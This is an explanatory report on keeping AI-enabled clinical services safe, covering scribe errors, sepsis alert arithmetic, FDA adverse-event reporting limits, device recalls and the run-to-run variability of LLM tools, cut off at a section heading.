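# Keeping AI-enabled clinical services safe: assessment, monitoring and governance

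## AI-enabled clinical services and who is responsible for their safety

An AI-enabled clinical service is a health service in which the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system can affect a patient's care. The service includes the staff, workflow and software around the system, because a prediction or drafted note affects a patient only when a person or another program acts on it. According to ONC, the US government's health IT office, hospitals have used predictive AI for decades. Predictive AI learns from past records to estimate, for example, which patients will soon return to hospital. Generative AI is newer and produces new text, usually with a large language model (LLM), which responds to text with text and can do many tasks it was not specifically built for.

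### Kinds of service, and how their errors reach patients

Sepsis alerts are a familiar form of risk prediction. The software reads vital signs and blood results from the electronic health record (EHR), estimates each inpatient's chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the estimate crosses a threshold. A missed case may delay treatment by hours, and a false alert may lead to unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics. Risk prediction can also go wrong because of what the software is designed to predict. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an algorithm that used spending on patients as a proxy for their medical need, and so systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. A service that allocates extra care using such scores gives those patients too little.

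Image-reading software can mark a suspicious shadow on a chest X-ray for the radiologist. A false mark can send a patient for another scan or a biopsy. Missing a real abnormality may do more harm, because a radiologist who trusts the software may look less carefully at an image it has not marked. Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong.

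An AI note-writer, also called an ambient scribe or, in the NHS, ambient voice technology, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning none of the nerve damage that underlies conditions such as multiple sclerosis. The note-writer dropped the word "null", and the patient heard that they had demyelination. The next doctor to open the record will probably take a wrong note as fact.

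Clinicians also put questions to LLMs directly. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* covers 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who sent 270 million queries to one platform, OpenEvidence, between January 2024 and June 2026. About half the queries concerned clinical decisions, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably least able to spot a bad answer. In research that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, reviewers found actively harmful LLM recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters at 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation.

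A chatbot for patients gives them answers without a clinician checking them first. The GP magazine Pulse reported on the British government's plan to add a tool named "My NHS GP" to the NHS App for non-urgent enquiries. The obvious danger is that an urgent enquiry may look non-urgent. If a chatbot tells someone with the first signs of a stroke to rest at home, the stroke may cause lasting damage before any professional knows of the conversation.

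AI agents can change the health record themselves. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, which turns the audio of a consultation into structured changes to the patient's chart. One clinician found that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, Hyperscribe had recorded them as hers. Such an error can spread further than one in a prose note, because other software can read a structured entry and act on it without anyone rereading the note.

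### How widely health services use generative AI

Most US hospitals used generative AI in 2025. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77% of 2,203 surveyed hospitals used generative AI and roughly two-thirds used predictive AI. Note-writing tools were the most common application of any kind (73%), followed by risk prediction for inpatients (70%). About 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images, and 32% had a chatbot for patients.

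*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, by the same three researchers (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), put generative AI use at 31.5% for 2024. The increase is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because the earlier paper's title refers to generative AI integrated with electronic health records, and the matching figure for 2025 is 61%, still nearly double in a year. A hospital can also answer yes in such a survey whether it uses generative AI in one ward or in every ward. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites a figure from the consultancy Deloitte that just 2% of health systems use generative AI across the whole organisation.

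Surveys of individual doctors also need careful reading. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) has a headline figure of 81%, but that includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. In the survey, 72% of doctors used AI for at least one task, up from 48% in 2024. The most common task was summarising research and standards of care (39%), and 17% used AI to assist diagnosis.

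Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,004 general practitioners (GPs) in Britain in January 2026 for *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*. Just over half (52%) used generative AI in clinical practice, up from about a quarter a year before. The respondents were volunteers from one doctors' website, so the rise deserves more weight than the exact percentage. Two-thirds of the users named ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, and 46% named Heidi Health, a note-writer. Among users, 28% used generative AI for differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. The choice of tool matters for safety because a practice can hardly check one that its doctors open in a browser without telling anyone.

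### Harm, hazard, clinical risk and near miss

The demyelination case illustrates the basic terms of safety work. A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm, which in this case is a draft note that omits the word "null". Harm is injury, delay, wrong or withheld treatment, or other damage to a patient, such as a course of drugs for a disease the patient does not have.

Clinical risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the tool drops a crucial "null" or "no" once in 50,000 notes and clinicians catch nine out of ten of these errors. A reversed result then goes uncorrected once in 500,000 notes. This is rare, but the consequences may be grave, and a hospital group that produces millions of notes a year should expect it to happen. Dropping the "no" from "no hay fever" could happen far more often and still pose a smaller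 risk.

If the GP compares the draft with the laboratory report and restores "null" before anyone acts on it, the event is a near miss, an error caught before it harmed anyone. Some real cases are harder to classify. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes a patient, also a healthcare professional, who found a misdiagnosis in an AI-written summary and got it corrected. The account mentions no wrong treatment, but the patient described "a very traumatising experience", which is harm under the definition above. A reporting system that counts only physical injury as harm would record the event as a near miss or not record it at all.

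Someone can intervene at several points between the hazard and the harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin divide this path into five stages: a weakness in the data or design, a faulty output, the way staff handle that output, the decision that follows, and the harm. In the demyelination case, the third stage failed, since anyone with the laboratory report could see the error. Their scheme also covers harm from correct outputs. For example, a screening model may correctly flag 300 patients a week to a clinic that can see 100, and the sickest may then wait behind the rest.

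### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

The standard measures for models that give a yes-or-no answer, such as a sepsis alert, come from counting four kinds of result. In a hypothetical example, a model assesses 10,000 patients, of whom 100 (1%) have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alerts | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Model stays silent | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
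| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition for whom the model alerts, here 95 of 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition for whom the model does not alert, here 9,405 of 9,900, also 95%. A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is that this patient has the condition. That is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. Despite the high sensitivity and specificity, it is only 95 of 590, or 16%, so about five in six alerts are false.

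The cause is arithmetic. Five per cent of a very large healthy group is many more people than 95% of a very small sick one. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. If the same model runs on a ward where 20% have it, the predictive value rises to 83%, with no change to the software. This is why a figure from the manufacturer's test population may say little about the alerts a particular hospital will get.

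Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but causes the model to miss more sick patients. If sensitivity falls to 70% while specificity rises to 99%, 41% of alerts are correct, but the model misses 30 sick patients instead of 5. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to either effect, because a model that never alerted would be right about 99% of these patients while missing every sick one.

False alerts do harm beyond wasted tests, because staff accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. Predictive value can also fall after launch. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used across the Veterans Health Administration, the US health system for former soldiers, whose predictive values fell and false positives rose over time. This is an example of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy.

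### Assurance, monitoring and governance

People in the field use "assurance", "monitoring" and "governance" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. Assurance means producing and checking evidence that a service is safe enough for a stated use. For a tool that writes consultation notes, a hospital might compare several hundred drafts with recordings of the consultations, including patients with strong accents or speech difficulties. Monitoring is repeated measurement once the service is in use, with set limits that trigger action. For example, the hospital might repeat the comparison on fifty notes a month and suspend the tool after two serious errors. Governance is the set of roles, procedures and decision rules behind both assurance and monitoring. This includes deciding who sets the error limit and who has the authority to switch the tool off, including outside working hours.

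Shah and colleagues use "governance" differently, to mean the whole cycle of monitoring, evaluating and improving a live system rather than evaluating it at a single point in time. Most of their paper's authors work for or with Hyperscribe's maker. The distinction is useful, but a manufacturer can run that cycle very well even if nobody at the hospital has decided who may withdraw the product.

### Who does what

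The manufacturer makes or sells the AI system. It states the intended use (the purpose, users and patients the product is for), tests the product against that statement and corrects faults. When Canvas Medical's Hyperscribe confused a patient with her father, the company rewrote the instructions for telling speakers apart and changed its speech-to-text supplier, neither of which a hospital could easily have done.

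The deployer is the health organisation that puts the system into use. It chooses the product, tests it on local patients, trains staff, monitors results and decides when to stop. A deployer that modifies a product also takes on part of the manufacturer's job, whether or not it has the manufacturer's testing staff. About half of the AI-using hospitals in the survey by Richwine and colleagues reported tools they had developed themselves. The researchers interpret these as mostly commercial models that the hospitals had modified, for example by rewriting the prompts. Small deployers can face the problem of policies that differ from area to area. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* found that much in English general practice depends on policies written by individual practices and by Integrated Care Boards, the NHS bodies that plan local services. Focus-group participants said that some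 boards forbid all AI use while others encourage it.

Clinicians check the AI's output and are responsible for how they use it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires users of these tools to check each note or letter before adding it to the record, and holds them responsible for keeping the record correct. This is a heavy responsibility for one busy person. Fortune (2025) reported that an NHS patient's record contained false diagnoses from an AI tool. Tools of that kind require a clinician's review, but the practice appeared not to have dealt with the errors before they entered the record.

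A regulator sets the conditions for selling a product and can act against it once it is on sale. In Britain this is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though their device rules apply only to software that the law treats as a medical device. The British rules may change. In September, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published recommendations for a new framework, including a chapter on responsibility across the whole system. The public had told it that accountability must remain clear.

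Accreditors examine health organisations rather than products. They inspect a hospital against published standards and decide whether to grant it a certificate. The best known in the United States is the Joint Commission, whose certification Garewal mentions in connection with hospital AI.

Patients have no formal responsibility for the safety of these services, but they catch errors that professionals miss, and Healthwatch heard several such stories. They can do this only if they know to look. Of 2,795 people in Healthwatch's poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of an AI note-writer being used, in many cases no doubt because none was. Healthwatch wants manufacturers, health services, professionals and regulators to have clear roles and clear liability for mistakes.

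Incident investigators work out why something went wrong so that other services can avoid it. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* describes an investigation into AI note-writers that England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has opened. It will examine how the tools have contributed, or may contribute, to patient harm, and how people locally and nationally understand who is accountable. HSSIB expects to publish in summer 2027. It has already found signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents are too immature to give confidence that anyone is spotting new risks. The Next Web counts 27 note-writers in use in England.

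## Finding and counting harm to patients

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often AI-enabled clinical services harm patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin reviewed device reports, experiments with clinicians, audits and trials, and found evidence of many ways harm can occur but no overall estimate of its frequency. People use several methods to look for harm, and those that help explain a single injury are usually poor for counting injuries.

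| Method | What people examine | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reports | Accounts of suspected deaths, injuries and malfunctions | That a kind of event happens at all | Events nobody recognised or reported |
| Recalls and safety notices | Manufacturers' corrections and warnings | Faults that the manufacturer decided to act on | Whether the fault hurt anyone |
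| Record audits | A sample of patient records, checked against the AI's output | How often errors reach the record | Rare errors, and harm that appears later |
| Equity audits | Errors and access to care by ethnicity, sex, age and so on | Unequal performance hidden by an average | Groups that the data records badly |
| Incident investigations | One event or a cluster, through interviews, logs and documents | How the harm came about | How common it is |

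### The path from a flaw to an injury

Most of these methods cover only part of the five-stage path that Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe. An algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019 shows how a flaw can pass from one stage to the next. US health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and it treated spending as a proxy for medical need.

1. *Upstream vulnerability.* Health services spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so spending was a biased measure of need.
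2. *AI behaviour.* The algorithm therefore gave Black patients scores that were too low for how ill they were.
3. *Human and workflow response.* Staff who see only a low score have little reason to question it.
4. *Decision.* A patient whose score falls below the cut-off gets no place on the programme.
5. *Harm.* Without regular calls from a nurse, a patient with heart failure may not mention her swollen ankles until she needs a hospital bed.

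The 2019 study showed that the scores were unequal, but the patient with heart failure is a hypothetical example. As Sebin and Karaman Sebin note, audits of this sort commonly stop at the model's output or the decision, so they rarely follow a patient as far as this example does.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the flaw. Suppose Ann and Beth have the same illnesses, but Beth struggles to get appointments, so the health service spends $9,000 a year on Ann and $6,000 on Beth. A model that predicts both sums to the dollar will still rank Beth as less needy. A flaw can also come from a measuring instrument. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through a fingertip, more often miss low oxygen in Black patients, and a model that uses their readings will inherit the error.

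Real events can skip stages or loop back. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a check for each stage: whether the target and data are valid, whether the model works locally, whether users can question it in practice, whether the clinic can absorb the extra work, and whether incidents reach someone who can learn from them. They present these checks as safeguards that still need testing, because there is little evidence so far that such processes reduce harm.

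A correct output can also lead to harm if the reader misunderstands it. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) imagine software that expresses a patient's diabetes risk in log odds, the logarithm of the odds, a scale that many statistical models use internally. A log odds of 2 means a probability of 88%, but a hurried clinician could easily misread it as 2% and send the patient home reassured. The software has worked as designed, and Babic and colleagues think no one would report an adverse event.

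### How MAUDE works

Much of the published evidence on injuries from medical AI comes from the US FDA's MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. It holds reports of suspected deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions for all kinds of medical devices, from hip implants to scanner software. The FDA receives more than two million such reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Researchers have to find the AI cases themselves by matching product names or clearance numbers against the FDA's separate list of AI-enabled devices.

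The duties to report, as given in FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, depend on who learns of the event:

| Who | What they must report | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
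| Importer | Malfunctions of the same kind | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or other "user facility" | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or other "user facility" | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals do not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, even one that could kill a patient if it happened again. If software misses a brain haemorrhage but a radiologist spots it in time, the manufacturer may have to file a report once it learns of the miss, but the hospital does not have to tell the manufacturer. Doctors' offices do not count as user facilities, so the reporting duties that apply to hospitals do not cover them. Staff can still report problems voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch programme.

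People can report an event without establishing that a device caused it, and a company that files a report does not admit fault by doing so. The number of reports can also differ from the number of events. If a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and a patient all report the same incident, the FDA's files hold four records of it, while some manufacturers are allowed to cover many malfunctions in one quarterly summary. Timing is also unreliable. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) describes a BMJ study of reports from September 2019 to December 2022, in which more than a million reports, nearly 30%, were late or had missing or invalid dates.

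The FDA is replacing MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single database for reports on all the products it regulates. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported the 11 March 2026 launch in *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*. The FDA planned to move device reports to the new database by the end of May, but in mid-July The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as updated monthly. The new system should make reports public sooner, but the FDA's announcement mentions no new duty to report and no count of how often people use each device.

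### What researchers have found in the reports

Lyell and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to characterise the AI reports. Of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, 16% described actual harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% described near misses (cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin). The 16% is a share of reports and does not measure the risk to patients. If manufacturers had filed twice as many reports of harmless malfunctions, the percentage would have fallen even though patients were no safer.

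Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reported a larger count in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. In November 2024 they searched MAUDE for each of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. They found 489 events for 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices had no reported events, which is weak evidence that they are safe. Devices cleared from 2021 onwards were less likely to have a report than older ones (2.0% against 7.1%), perhaps only because they had been on sale for less time.

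In a similar exercise covering 823 devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, Babic and colleagues found 943 reports. That is nearly twice Lin and colleagues' total from a fairly similar list. The difference is probably due more to how each team matched reports to products than to any change in safety.

Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies bacteria and a home blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). (Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but their own breakdown by product code gives the four largest codes about 82%.) A product may have many reports because it is bad, because it is popular, or because its manufacturer takes reporting seriously. A low count doesn't show that a product is safe. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rhythms remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send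 emergency alerts to the right people.

The reports also lack basic details. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional, and 32% had no date for the event. These gaps were larger than in reports on other devices. They matter more for AI because the same model can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients.

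### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. TruDi had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about it, one of which described an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 more unconfirmed reports, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News.

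The reports describe at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Fluid from around the brain leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, told Reuters that there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and the system or its AI. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

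A jump from eight reports to 100 looks damning, but neither number comes with a count of operations. Suppose, with made-up figures, that surgeons had used TruDi in 4,000 operations before the change. Eight reports would then be 2 per 1,000 operations. What the later 100 reports mean depends entirely on how many operations followed:

| Operations after the change (made up) | Reports | Reports per 1,000 operations | Compared with before |
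|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | Five times as high |
| 50,000 | 100 | 2 | The same |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | Half |

The number of uses is the denominator of the rate, and MAUDE does not contain it. Even a hospital group that knew the denominator would have another unknown to deal with, because

number of reports = number of uses × incidents per use × reports per incident.

In the middle row, with 50,000 operations after the change, staff might have reported one incident in twenty before the change and one in five afterwards, perhaps because publicity had made them more watchful. There would then have been 160 incidents in 4,000 operations before the change and 500 in 50,000 after it. The incident rate would have fallen from 40 to 10 per 1,000 operations, even though reports rose from 8 to 100. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* accordingly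 warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow them over time or compare devices.

None of this shows that TruDi is safe, and ten reported injuries, including two strokes, are reason enough to investigate further. Sales or billing records could supply the number of operations, and surgeons with no ties to the company could review a sample of cases, including unreported ones.

### Recalls and safety notices

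In the United States, a recall can mean that a manufacturer withdraws a product from sale or corrects one already in use, for instance with a software patch. In Europe, manufacturers announce corrective actions in field safety notices, which national regulators publish. Recalls and field safety notices are better evidence of a fault than one user's complaint, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs fixing, but the fault may have nothing to do with AI.

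Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls of 40 devices, for reasons including a short battery life, a probe handle that might crack, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Software problems caused 85 of the recalls. Some of these problems are easy to connect with harm. One program could flip images, and another could bring up a different patient when a doctor compared scans. But even these could be ordinary programming errors rather than errors of a trained model.

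Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, tested whether devices authorised on weaker evidence were recalled more often. They followed 903 AI-enabled devices from FDA authorisation to August 2024, using MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%), and the median time to recall was 458 days.

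| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

A threefold difference may be weaker evidence for requiring clinical studies than it appears, because the groups may differ in other ways. Among devices that combine software with hardware, 12.1% had a recall, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices, and hardware can break for reasons that no study of an algorithm would catch.

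Ren and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for such differences. They estimated that devices with missing study information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. They still treat the result as a sign of higher risk because they had chosen a looser test, an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1. The result is a reasonable hint that a clinical study prevents recalls, but it is far from proof.

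The most common problem among the recalled devices was that people did not use them as the manufacturer expected, which affected 12 devices. Problems with software operation affected 11, and wrong or unexpected output affected 10. The differences are tiny, and one device can fall into several categories, but the ranking fits the idea that the staff and workflow around a model matter as much as the model.

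Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no MAUDE report or European safety notice that the researchers could match to them. A hospital that relied on those sources would have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices.

### Events that nobody reports

Staff under-reported device problems long before AI. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the protocol for a systematic review, gives three reasons: staff do not connect the event with a device, do not know how to report it, or work in a place where people seldom report anything. The first is especially likely with AI. A broken infusion pump is easy to notice, but when a model fails to flag a patient who then deteriorates, staff see only that the patient got worse and may not remember that a model was running.

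Useless tools can also escape notice. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical triage product so unhelpful that emergency doctors ignore it. Nobody has an obvious reason to tell the manufacturer, and poor usability is not ordinarily a reportable event. The hospital keeps paying for the product because it believes the product is helping to sort patients, and the regulator has no record of a problem.

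### Isolating the AI's part

Even a detailed report may not show whether the AI was at fault. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, and at least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others could include hardware faults, such as a cracked casing, and AI errors that the person reporting did not recognise.

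Classifying reports by outcome adds to the confusion. Babic and colleagues read the two reports in their set that MAUDE classed as deaths. Both concerned users of the home glucose monitor, and nobody attributed either death to the device. In another case, a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a service that analyses blood flow in the heart. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and further tests showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to one of its analysts rather than the software. The service gave the patient false reassurance either way, but whoever has to prevent the next error needs to know the cause, because an analyst's mistake and a software fault need different fixes.

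Manufacturers often investigate reports about their own devices, and they have both the logs and an interest in the outcome. There were at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16, that its device had missed only one event, and that nobody was harmed. It attributed some of the other reports to problems with displaying data, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case. Its account may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it.

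Babic and colleagues would like independent investigators to examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. That would be slow and hard to fit within a ten-day deadline, but an investigation after filing could serve much the same purpose. HSSIB's inquiry into AI note-writers in England is a broader version of the idea. Any investigator will depend on what the hospital recorded at the time, especially the software version, the output on the screen and what staff did next.

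### Errors that appear only across many patients

Some failures can't be detected from any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% probability of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No single patient's outcome can prove the device wrong, because an 80% chance of having the disease leaves a 20% chance of not having it. The error is obvious only across the whole group, so a system built on individual reports will never receive a report of it.

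Equity audits compare groups to find this kind of failure, but the data they need is often missing. Lin and colleagues found that public FDA summaries gave the demographic make-up of the study population for only 31 of 691 devices, and reported any assessment of bias for 60. Hospitals can run the comparison on their own patients, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin caution that poor demographic records can limit these audits too. If a hospital has not recorded ethnicity for a third of its patients, and those patients differ from the rest, the audit may miss the people most at risk.

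Record audits can measure how often errors occur because reviewers know how many records they have examined. The reviewers in the Kenyan clinics could therefore give a rate of harmful recommendations, although a harmful recommendation does not always injure a patient. Audits are less practical for rare errors. If reviewers read 300 notes and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, because the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of notes. To rule out a rate above 1 in 50,000, they would have to read 150,000 notes without finding a single error. For errors that rare, a hospital has to rely on reports from staff and patients, even though these are imperfect.

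### Tools outside device reporting

Many AI tools that affect care are not covered by device reporting because the law does not treat them as medical devices. Examples include a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor asks about a dose and, most likely, AI that an insurer uses to decide whether to pay for a treatment.

Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, reports on a pilot that aims to cut wasteful procedures in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people over 65. Keith Magnuson, who is 83 and has a painful narrowing of the lower spine, needed approval for a steroid injection that was part of a planned procedure. Medicare refused it three times, although his doctors sent more documentation. After the third refusal, he learned that AI had made the decision.

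Magnuson remained in pain, and if the injection was appropriate, withholding it was a harm. One patient's account cannot show whether a human reviewer applying the same coverage rules would have approved the injection. Appeal records would be more useful for finding a pattern. If human reviewers overturned a large share of the AI's refusals, that would suggest that many were wrong, though the records would still omit patients who gave up without appealing.

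## What makes generative and changing models hard to test

Incident reports, recalls and audits mostly find harm after a service has reached patients. The purpose of testing is to find faults sooner, and for most medical devices the method is fairly simple. The maker of software that looks for lung cancer on CT scans might collect 1,000 scans with known diagnoses, run the software once on each, and publish its sensitivity and specificity. Those figures are a fair guide to the next patient's result if four assumptions hold:

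- The product is fixed. The clinic runs the same software that the maker tested, and a given scan always gets the same result.
- The intended use is narrow. Staff feed in chest scans and want to know one thing about them.
- Someone can check the answer, for instance against a biopsy.
- The surroundings are stable, so next year's patients, scanners and staff resemble those in the test.

No device meets all four perfectly, but a scan reader can come close, while a tool built on an LLM can fail all four. Regulators in Britain and the United States have acknowledged the problem. Britain's National Commission found that current approaches suit products that are "easier to reliably assess at a single point in time", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of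 Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for comments and sets no policy. In it, the FDA warns that methods for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative devices, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

### Three meanings of "adaptive"

In MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology group, says that generative AI "can evolve after its initial deployment". People call such systems "adaptive", a word that covers three different things.

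Some models could keep learning in use. Data from Monday's patients would change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so Tuesday's patients would get a slightly different model. This is probably rare in clinics, because regulators generally authorise a particular version. An LLM's weights do not normally change during a conversation. A chatbot with a "memory" may seem to learn, usually because the software adds saved notes about the user to the next prompt.

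Suppliers often update their software. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that traced FDA-approved radiology AI devices through their time on the market, and report that 44.9% had software-version updates. The figure includes any new version, so a menu fix may count as much as a retrained model, and it doesn't show whether the updates made the devices better or worse. Still, for nearly half of these devices, the original accuracy figures may describe software that hospitals no longer run. Version histories are also poorly linked to adverse events, so an investigator may struggle to establish which version processed a patient's scan.

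The last meaning of "changing" is that answers vary with the prompt, the patient's record and the user, even when nobody has changed the model. This applies to almost every LLM tool, including the note-writing software that most US hospitals now use.

### Asking the same question twice

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt may therefore produce a recommendation for antibiotics on one run and for another blood test on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token.

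A model in the cloud can give different outputs for the same input, even at a temperature of zero. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of software that removes names and other identifying details from clinical notes, explains why. Computers round their sums, so processors that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference may change which one the model picks, and everything after that token can change too.

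*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes an experiment that sent identical requests to 14 commercial deployments, each a particular model accessed through a particular supplier's service. Within a day, nine deployments changed their output on at least 48 of 49 fairly short prompts, and only three repeated every answer exactly. Many of the differences may have been harmless changes of wording, since a single altered character counted as a change.

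Agreement between runs is much higher when the model only has to choose an option. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), models picked the same answer in all three runs for 92.3% to 100% of questions. Treatment advice was less consistent. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, all three runs agreed fully for only 61 (67.8%) of 90 combinations of a patient case and a guideline. Harder cases do not always produce more variation. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* found less variation on real rare-disease cases than on questions from the US medical licensing exam.

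An average score can hide whether a model fails consistently on the same cases or occasionally on any case. Suppose one model always fails the same 5 cases out of 100, while another fails each case in 5% of runs. Both score about 95%. A doctor who asks the first model again will get the same wrong answer, whereas asking the second again will usually expose the mistake. Testers can't distinguish the two models by running each case only once.

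The variation matters more when software acts on the output. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 tasks in a simulated patient record, such as ordering a test or a drug, and repeated each task five times with identical inputs. With the larger of their two models at a temperature of 0.7, the agent placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them it placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28 it changed a coded value, a dose or the substance to be measured. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark marked all five runs as fails, so its scores did not show that the orders had varied.

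These were small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and this one passed only 18% of runs, so the rates are a poor guide to the best current systems. The smaller model, at a temperature of 0.05, varied its orders in only 3 of 20 tasks, and never in their clinical content. The weakness in the scoring still applies to the best current systems. Ordering nothing and ordering the wrong dose are both scored simply as fails, but a hospital would need different safeguards against them.

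### Different words, records and routes

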